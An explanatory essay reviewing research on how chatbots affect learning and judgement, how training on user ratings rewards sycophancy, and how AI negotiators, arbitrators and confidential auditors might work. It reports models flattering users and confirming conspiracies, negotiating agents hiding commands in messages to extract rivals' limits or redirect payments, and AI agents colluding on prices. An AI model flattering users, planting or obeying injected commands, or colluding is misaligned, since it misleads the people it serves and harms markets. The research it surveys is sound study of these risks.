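A person can get correct answers from a chatbot without becoming better at finding them. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4 or with only their books and notes. They then took an exam on the same material without help.

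| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer. They didn't realise they had learned less, which is a good reason to distrust studies that rely on people's own reports of how much they learned.

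The researchers instructed the tutor to give hints instead of full solutions. This prevented the loss, but exam scores didn't rise, even though students did much better in practice. The hints may not explain all of the benefit, because the researchers also gave the tutor the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The ordinary chatbot had neither and was wrong about half the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which also makes their answers more tempting to copy.

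Adults can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn unfamiliar software tools, some with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI users averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users weren't significantly faster either. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but they had chosen their own approach, so they may have been more motivated. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) similarly found that political learning depended more on people's engagement than on the chatbot's explanations.

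Evidence about critical thinking in general is weaker. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 office workers. They reported thinking less critically when using AI if they had more confidence in it, and more critically if they had more confidence in themselves. These are self-reports, and they can't show which came first. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) found weaker connections between brain regions when people wrote essays with ChatGPT. Only 18 of its 54 participants returned for the final session, and the weaker connections may only mean that the task took less effort.

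All of these studies looked at people who were still learning a skill or who skipped some thinking on one occasion. The better-known evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes from medicine and doesn't involve chatbots. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before they started using AI, and in 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. The patients or the workload may have changed, so the AI may not have caused the whole decline.

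The closest evidence on judging news and arguments is still the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, in which people's unaided judgement didn't improve. Nobody has yet followed a large group of ordinary chatbot users for years and tested their reasoning without AI. So although it is reasonable to believe that copying answers prevents learning, it is premature to conclude that chatbots have made adults worse at thinking.

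### Why users reward flattery

When people ask for advice, there is often no fact to look up, and a chatbot can please them by taking their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

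They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. Some got a chatbot that tended to take their side, and others got one that didn't. A single conversation with the flattering chatbot made people more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

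This creates a problem for developers, because many of them train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and a chatbot trained this way can learn to flatter if people prefer flattery. People rate replies or choose the better of two. A second model learns to predict these judgments, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly.

Suppose 100 people describe a quarrel to an adviser, and half of them were in the wrong. An honest adviser gets a thumbs-up from all 50 who were right and 20 who were wrong, or 70 in all. A flattering adviser tells everyone they were right and gets 90. Judged by thumbs-ups, the flattering adviser is better, even though it misled 50 people. Most of them can't tell they were misled, because "you were right" reads the same whether or not it is true.

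In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for more serious cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI system rated each relevant conversation for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or let it make personal decisions for them.

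Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

In the worst cases, Claude repeatedly confirmed that a user was the victim of a conspiracy, or declared a user's partner "toxic" after hearing only one side. Some users asked what to say to someone they were dating and sent Claude's messages word for word. Flattery was a much more common cause of distorted beliefs than invented facts, so a chatbot could pass a factual accuracy test and still distort users' beliefs.

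The ratings measure risk, so many of these users may not have been harmed. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't fit their values, often expressing regret with phrases such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The study also covers only one company's users, and other chatbots may behave differently.

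Sharma and colleagues compared these results with users' ratings, using a separate set of conversations that people had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received above-average approval, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval was below average only where people had acted or made a moral judgement against their own values, and these people often expressed regret. User ratings can therefore help identify mistakes that users notice, but they tend to be above average when a mistake goes unnoticed.

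Training doesn't have to follow users' ratings. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that took over the user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. The replies the model chose took over the user's judgement about as often as randomly chosen ones. It had learned neither to avoid such replies nor to favour them as strongly as users' ratings might suggest.

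### Personal advisers that interrupt

Forethought has sketched a different kind of personal adviser, which it calls an "angel-on-the-shoulder", to help people make decisions they will still agree with later. One version, reflection scaffolding, would use Socratic questions to help people understand a difficult situation. Another, the guardian angel, would run in the background and warn people when they were about to do something they might regret. Other sketches include briefings before a decision, lessons fitted to a person's interests, and recommendation systems optimised for long-term approval instead of clicks.

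The coach is almost the opposite of the chatbot use Sharma and colleagues observed, in which a user asks "what should I say?" and receives a finished message. Researchers have tested parts of the idea. The mathematics tutor in Turkey gave hints before answers, and Revel found that reflecting with a chatbot before a group discussion modestly improved the discussion. Neither experiment shows that these methods help people make better decisions in their own lives.

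*AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) tested a predecessor of the guardian angel. People discussed a divisive political subject online, and an AI assistant suggested rewording some messages before they were sent. The writer could accept the suggestion, edit the message or send the original. The assistant improved the quality of the conversations and made people more committed to treating opponents with respect. But everyone in the experiment was having a difficult conversation, so the assistant didn't have to decide when to interrupt.

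In daily life, that would be the hard part. Suppose a person regrets one message in 500. A guardian angel catches 90% of the messages they would regret and wrongly flags only 2% of the others. Over 500 messages it gives 0.9 correct warnings and about 10 false ones, so only 8% of its warnings are right:

0.9 / (0.9 + 499 × 0.02) = 0.08

Most people would soon stop reading the warnings, so the angel would have to give them only in situations where mistakes are common or very damaging, such as a large payment to a stranger.

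Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, though, a verdict of "unsure" made people more likely to believe false headlines. The effect of stated uncertainty therefore depends on what people believed beforehand.

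Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations and sources affected 308 people's reliance on AI answers. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the AI provided sources. Adding links takes little work, so Grok's tendency to omit them looks easy to fix.

Forethought's standard of long-term approval would also fix part of the problem with ratings. A company could ask users a month later whether they were glad they had followed the advice, and many who regretted sending a message the chatbot wrote would say no. But most of the people who had adopted false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' study still held them, so they would probably still approve of the chatbot. To catch those cases, developers need tests of honesty that don't depend on the user's opinion.

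A guardian angel would also have to read most of what its user writes. That is a strong reason to run it on the user's own device, as Buterin does with the assistant that reads his email. A small local model can probably recognise an angry message but is less likely to recognise a bad investment or a subtle manipulation.

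## AI negotiators and confidential inspectors

An AI negotiator can make and accept offers on its user's behalf, whereas an adviser leaves the decision to the user. Negotiations between parties with different interests often fail even when a deal would benefit both sides. One reason is that each side hides the worst terms it would accept, hoping to get better ones. Another is that neither side can check whether the other keeps its promises without seeing its secrets. A chemical company, for example, can't easily prove that it makes no weapons without letting outsiders study its processes.

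### Why people walk away from good deals

Suppose someone would sell a bicycle for $40 or more, and a buyer would pay up to $60. Any price in between would leave both better off. But neither knows the other's limit, so the buyer offers less than $60, the seller asks for more than $40, and they may never agree on a price.

In a standard economic model of this problem, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 could stand for $100. Each person knows only their own number. Both write down an offer, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers.

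Honest offers would be a mistake here. If the buyer offers slightly less than the bicycle is worth to them, they pay less in every deal that still goes through, and they lose only deals that would have gained them almost nothing. The seller has the same reason to ask for more. In the simplest equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the offers are:

buyer's offer = 2/3 × value + 1/12

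seller's offer = 2/3 × cost + 1/4

The buyer with a limit of $60 therefore offers about $48, the seller with a limit of $40 asks for about $52, and there is no sale. With these strategies, people trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least a quarter, or $25. If every beneficial deal took place, the average gain would be 1/6. The actual average is 9/64, or about 84% of that:

(9/64) / (1/6) = 0.84

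As many as 44% of the beneficial deals fail, but they are the ones with the least to gain.

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mediator or set of rules can make every beneficial trade happen if both limits are private, it is uncertain whether a beneficial deal exists, people are free to walk away, and nobody outside the deal adds money. In the example, no mediator can achieve more than 84%.

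A mediator with money to spend could charge the buyer the seller's stated cost and pay the seller the buyer's stated value, so that neither could improve their own price by lying. But the mediator would collect $40 for the bicycle and pay out $60.

Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit. An AI mediator can make haggling easier, and it can find trades across several issues, such as a lower rent in return for a longer lease. But it could avoid the theorem's result only by learning what prices each side would accept without having to ask them. It might learn a company's costs from its accounts, but no document records what a bicycle is worth to someone.

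### Delegates and a neutral mediator

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, part of its 2026 series of proposals, accepts that people will sometimes do best by misleading a mediator. Forethought hopes to design systems in which lying rarely helps much, or in which people can't tell when it would.

The sketches cover six tools. Fast facilitation would help groups decide, much as the Habermas Machine does. Background networking would search people's profiles for partners they would not otherwise find. Structured transparency would compare what public institutions say with their internal records. Forethought cites the British Post Office, whose faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. The other tools would negotiate deals, settle disputes and check that people keep their promises. Forethought also proposes "charter tech", which would search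 constitutions and company rules for weaknesses before somebody exploits them.

In automated negotiation, each person tells an AI delegate what they want, and the delegate asks about anything unclear. The delegates then talk to a mediator run by a third party, which can be told each side's limits but must not pass them on. The mediator looks for a deal that everyone would like, and each delegate brings the proposal back to its user and explains why better terms would be hard to get.

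If the buyer and seller of the bicycle both told this mediator the truth, it could propose $50 immediately. But if the buyer claimed a limit of $45 and the mediator split the difference, the price would fall to $42.50. A delegate that serves the buyer well might make that false claim more convincingly than the buyer could.

Forethought thinks people can already experiment with AI delegates in low-stakes negotiations, such as where to set an office thermostat. It says important negotiations need better security than exists today, and delegates that pursue their users' real interests instead of flattering them.

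### Disputes too small for a court

Cheap arbitration could enable some deals by making promises enforceable. A designer may refuse a $2,000 job for a stranger because suing over an unpaid fee would cost $5,000. If an AI arbitrator could settle the dispute for $50, the designer could take the job, and the client would have less reason to cheat.

In Forethought's design, the system reads the contract before anyone signs it and asks both sides to confirm its interpretation. If a dispute arises, it collects messages and payment records, interviews each side, simulates a debate between reasonable views and explains its decision. It can then release money that the parties set aside in advance. The losing side can pay a small fee for a more thorough automated review, or a larger fee for a human one, and can ultimately go to court.

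AI can already do simple versions of most of these steps, but it struggles with conflicting digital evidence about physical events, such as whether a parcel arrived damaged. It is also unclear how readily courts would enforce its decisions. Forethought suggests having an AI system decide the same cases as an ordinary arbitration firm, with only the firm's rulings being binding. Comparing the two sets of rulings would be a cheap way to find serious errors, but it could miss biases that the AI and the firm share.

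### An inspector that forgets what it saw

In confidential verification, two organisations agree on a list of questions about one of them. An AI auditor reads that organisation's files and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then writes a report in which it answers the questions and states whether it had good access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The system then deletes the files.

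*LLMs as trusted mediators*, a post on a discussion forum, applies a similar idea to AI companies. These companies might agree to joint safety measures, but none wants its rivals to know how advanced its models are or what terms it would accept. Each would encrypt this information and send it to an AI mediator.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) worked out in *NDAI Agreements* how such secrecy could help an inventor. The title combines "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) with "AI". An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once they have seen it they can copy it without paying. The English clockmaker John Harrison, for example, revealed his method of finding longitude at sea and then waited forty years for his full reward. With an AI agent inspecting the invention in place of a person, the computer can erase what the agent has seen if the deal falls through.

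The agents meet inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. The environment can also produce an attestation, a signed proof of which program is running. The investor gives their agent a maximum budget. The inventor's agent then shows the investor's agent the whole invention, and the two bargain. If they agree, the system releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes everything.

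Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the investor's help and $400,000 without it. If the investor could steal it, the inventor would keep it secret and earn $400,000. If the agents negotiate in secure hardware, they can safely share the extra $600,000. If they split it equally, the investor pays the inventor $700,000 and gains $300,000.

The agents can make mistakes, but the budget limits how much the investor can overpay, and the inventor's agent can refuse an offer that is too low. In one of Stephenson and colleagues' examples, the investor could still profit with errors up to 50% larger than it could tolerate without the budget limit.

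An AI auditor could use the same hardware. The system would release the agreed answers instead of an invention, then delete the files and the auditor's working notes.

### What people still have to trust

According to *LLMs as trusted mediators*, the parties would have to trust only the hardware and the code. That is still a lot to trust, since attackers periodically break into secure hardware. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a secret between several providers, so that a thief would need several providers to cooperate.

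As an example, suppose each break-in has a 50% chance of detection, and every provider involved pays a $1 million penalty if anyone notices. A single provider with the whole secret would have no reason to steal it if it was worth less than $1 million. If three providers have to cooperate, the chance that nobody detects any of the break-ins is only 12.5%, and they have to share the proceeds. The secret is then safe up to a value of $21 million:

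3 × (0.875 / 0.125) × $1 million = $21 million

This assumes that the break-ins are independent. If all three providers use the same chip, one flaw could expose every part of the secret without anyone's cooperation.

Attestation can prove which AI model is running, but not that the model's judgement is sound. Experts can read a short conventional program and see what it will do, but they can't find a language model's biases that way. The organisation under inspection could also withhold incriminating files, or hide instructions in the files it provides to mislead the auditor. If the auditor made a mistake, deletion would make it very hard to find out why.

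Even correct answers can reveal too much. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so 20 answers are enough to identify one number among a million:

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

The parties therefore have to limit the questions before the inspection begins.

The agents must also detect when it is safe to reveal information. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten language models to discuss inventions with a buyer's agent. Another model scored how much they revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

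| What the seller's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in secure hardware | 0.45 |
| It is in secure hardware, and a check confirms this | 0.47 |
| It is in secure hardware, but the check fails | 0.09 |

Every model became more guarded when the check failed. When it succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. An unproven claim of security alone raised average disclosure by almost half, and a dishonest buyer could exploit this.

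Bottazzi and Park only simulated the hardware and the check. A user could avoid some of the problem by having ordinary software verify the attestation first, then telling the agent exactly what it may reveal. But the protection does little good if the agent trusts a false claim or withholds information it could safely share.

### Tournaments between AI negotiators

Researchers know more about how AI agents bargain than about how they behave in secure hardware. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for AI negotiators. The agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, took part in about 120,000 negotiations over furniture prices, leases and job offers.

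Agents instructed to be warm reached agreement more often, but on worse terms than colder agents. Dominant agents got better terms. In the negotiations over several issues, warm agents still earned more overall because fewer of their talks ended without a deal.

The agents that claimed the most value hid commands in their messages that made the other agent reveal its strategy and the offers it was prepared to make, a trick that wouldn't work on people. A delegate that knows its user's limit can therefore be a liability. In the bicycle example, a seller who learned that the buyer would pay $60 could hold out for nearly all of it. The other agents rated the hidden commands very poorly, so the method didn't win the overall prize.

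The overall winner planned carefully before it negotiated and protected its plans from hidden commands. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked near the top for the value it created, the share it claimed and the impression it left on the other side. Good preparation evidently works for AI as it does for people, but anyone who deploys an AI negotiator also has to defend it against hidden commands.

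A language model may not be the best choice for plain haggling over a price. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers competed for partners. Nine language models did significantly worse than the two strongest purpose-built programs in 32 of 36 comparisons, and never did significantly better. The models were fairly small and ran on a single workstation, and one failed mainly because it kept exceeding the 90-second time limit, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models. Some of the researchers work for a freight technology company.

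The same tournament shows why one-to-one tests can mislead. One program had been trained only in isolated negotiations. When shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them, the share of rounds in which it found a partner fell from 62% to 16%.

### A marketplace that rewards speed

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI assistants bought meals and building services for imaginary customers, while other agents represented the businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating, and the assistant had to find the cheapest place that offered both.

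When the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches, the best models came close to the ideal result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. As the list of results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), but only 4% with GPT-4o.

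The assistants also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever accepted the third. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from cooking better food or lowering its prices. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found a similar weakness in a trading game, where language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers.

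Some businesses tried to cheat with invented awards, false warnings about competitors or hidden commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts, but hidden commands could redirect all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. Newer models may be better at both searching and resisting manipulation. Customers whose assistants run on older or cheaper models would remain easier to exploit.

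### Bargaining for real people

In the *Choose Your Agent* experiment, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. In different games, players could use an AI adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on their own ideas, or a delegate that traded for them.

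People preferred the adviser (44%) to the delegate (19%), but total gains rose significantly only when a delegate was available. All three tools could produce good proposals, but people often changed or ignored those from the adviser and the coach. Gains also rose by 21.6% for players who weren't using the delegate, because its proposals gave them better trades to accept.

This is encouraging for Forethought's plan, but the AI knew the chips' exact values, and real people can't always say what they want. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents traded without asking for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the goods, and one received a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

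Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, differences of roughly 12% to 13% of the average price of about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

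People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

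The participants were volunteers from one company and the stakes were low, but random assignment still makes this good evidence that a stronger model can get better terms. The experiment also shows why customer satisfaction would be a poor way to detect the problem, because people rarely learn what a better negotiator would have got for them.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea with books in six offices. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about people's tastes. Again, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Better bargaining can't help an agent that doesn't know what its user wants, and the obvious remedy is to give it access to more private information.

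### When the wrong people reach agreement

The main objection to coordination tools is that they could also help criminals trust one another. Forethought itself warns that confidential tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise, or a small group plan a coup.

AI agents may collude without being told to. Bansal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, in which language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Prices settled above the competitive level, although the models had no instructions to collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, failures of coordination and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Knudsen (2026), in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*, describes the collusion as cooperation on prices. These experiments show that AI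 agents can collude, but not how often they do so in real markets.

Fast responses to price cuts help explain how collusion can last without a secret agreement. Suppose two shops each earn $50 a day when both charge high prices and $30 when both charge low ones. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $80 a day until the rival responds. If that takes a week, the shop gains $210, and it takes more than ten days of low prices to lose that gain. If the rival's AI agent responds after an hour, the shop gains only $1.25 and loses it after an hour and a half of low prices. Both shops therefore have good reason to keep prices high.

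Deliberate cartels are usually fragile because members secretly sell more than they agreed to, and no court will enforce the agreement. A confidential auditor could confirm that each member was keeping to its quota, and an automated arbitrator could fine those who cheated. Deleting their records would then leave investigators with little evidence.

An officer planning a coup may go to prison if he approaches the wrong colleague. A matchmaking system could keep every name secret until enough officers had joined. The same system could help employees who all want to report a dangerous manager but are afraid to be first. Its designers couldn't block one use and allow the other unless they knew what people were planning.

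### Whether open versions favour defence

Forethought answers that better coordination would also help the rest of society organise against such groups. It expects others to build these tools anyway, with less thought for the risks. It also considers some versions hard to misuse, such as transparent facilitation and charter tech that everyone can use.

There is a good argument for the transparent versions. Five conspirators can easily talk to one another, since there are only ten pairs of them. A thousand tenants who want to negotiate with their landlord form 499,500 pairs:

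1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

A tool that makes group discussion easier therefore helps the tenants much more than the conspirators. The conspirators' main problem is trust, and an open record of their discussions would make that problem worse.

The argument doesn't extend to confidential tools, which give conspirators the secrecy they need. But a weapons treaty or a safety agreement between AI companies may need that secrecy too. Forethought's reply is therefore most convincing for facilitation and least convincing for confidential verification, which could make some of the most valuable agreements possible.

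One compromise would be an auditor that accepts only types of question on a published list. It might check whether a laboratory had kept to a safety limit, but not whether a company had kept its prices high. Outsiders could then see what kind of agreement the auditor was enforcing without seeing anyone's secrets. But somebody would have to decide which questions to allow, and Buterin wants to avoid that kind of central power. Conspirators with enough money could also build an auditor without the restriction.

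Wide access won't happen automatically either. Forethought expects computing costs to favour rich users of coordination tools, as with forecasting tools, and expects governments to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues also warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that markets of AI agents could increase inequality. Project Deal suggests that giving everyone an agent isn't enough if some people have better ones. Charter tech carries a similar risk, because the first group to find a weakness in a constitution can exploit it instead of reporting it.

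Expecting others to build the tools anyway is a reason to influence their design. It is a weaker reason to speed up confidential versions, because a cartel could use them as soon as they worked, while courts and regulators would need time to adapt.

Forethought expects that a good version of each tool exists, but it isn't confident which versions are best, and "we haven't seen convincing analysis on this from others either". Researchers could begin testing versions on price-fixing, which is easy to measure. In a simulated market like Microsoft's, they could give the same coordination tool to sellers who want to keep prices high and to customers who want to bargain as a group. If prices rose, that version would favour the cartel, even though both sides had it.
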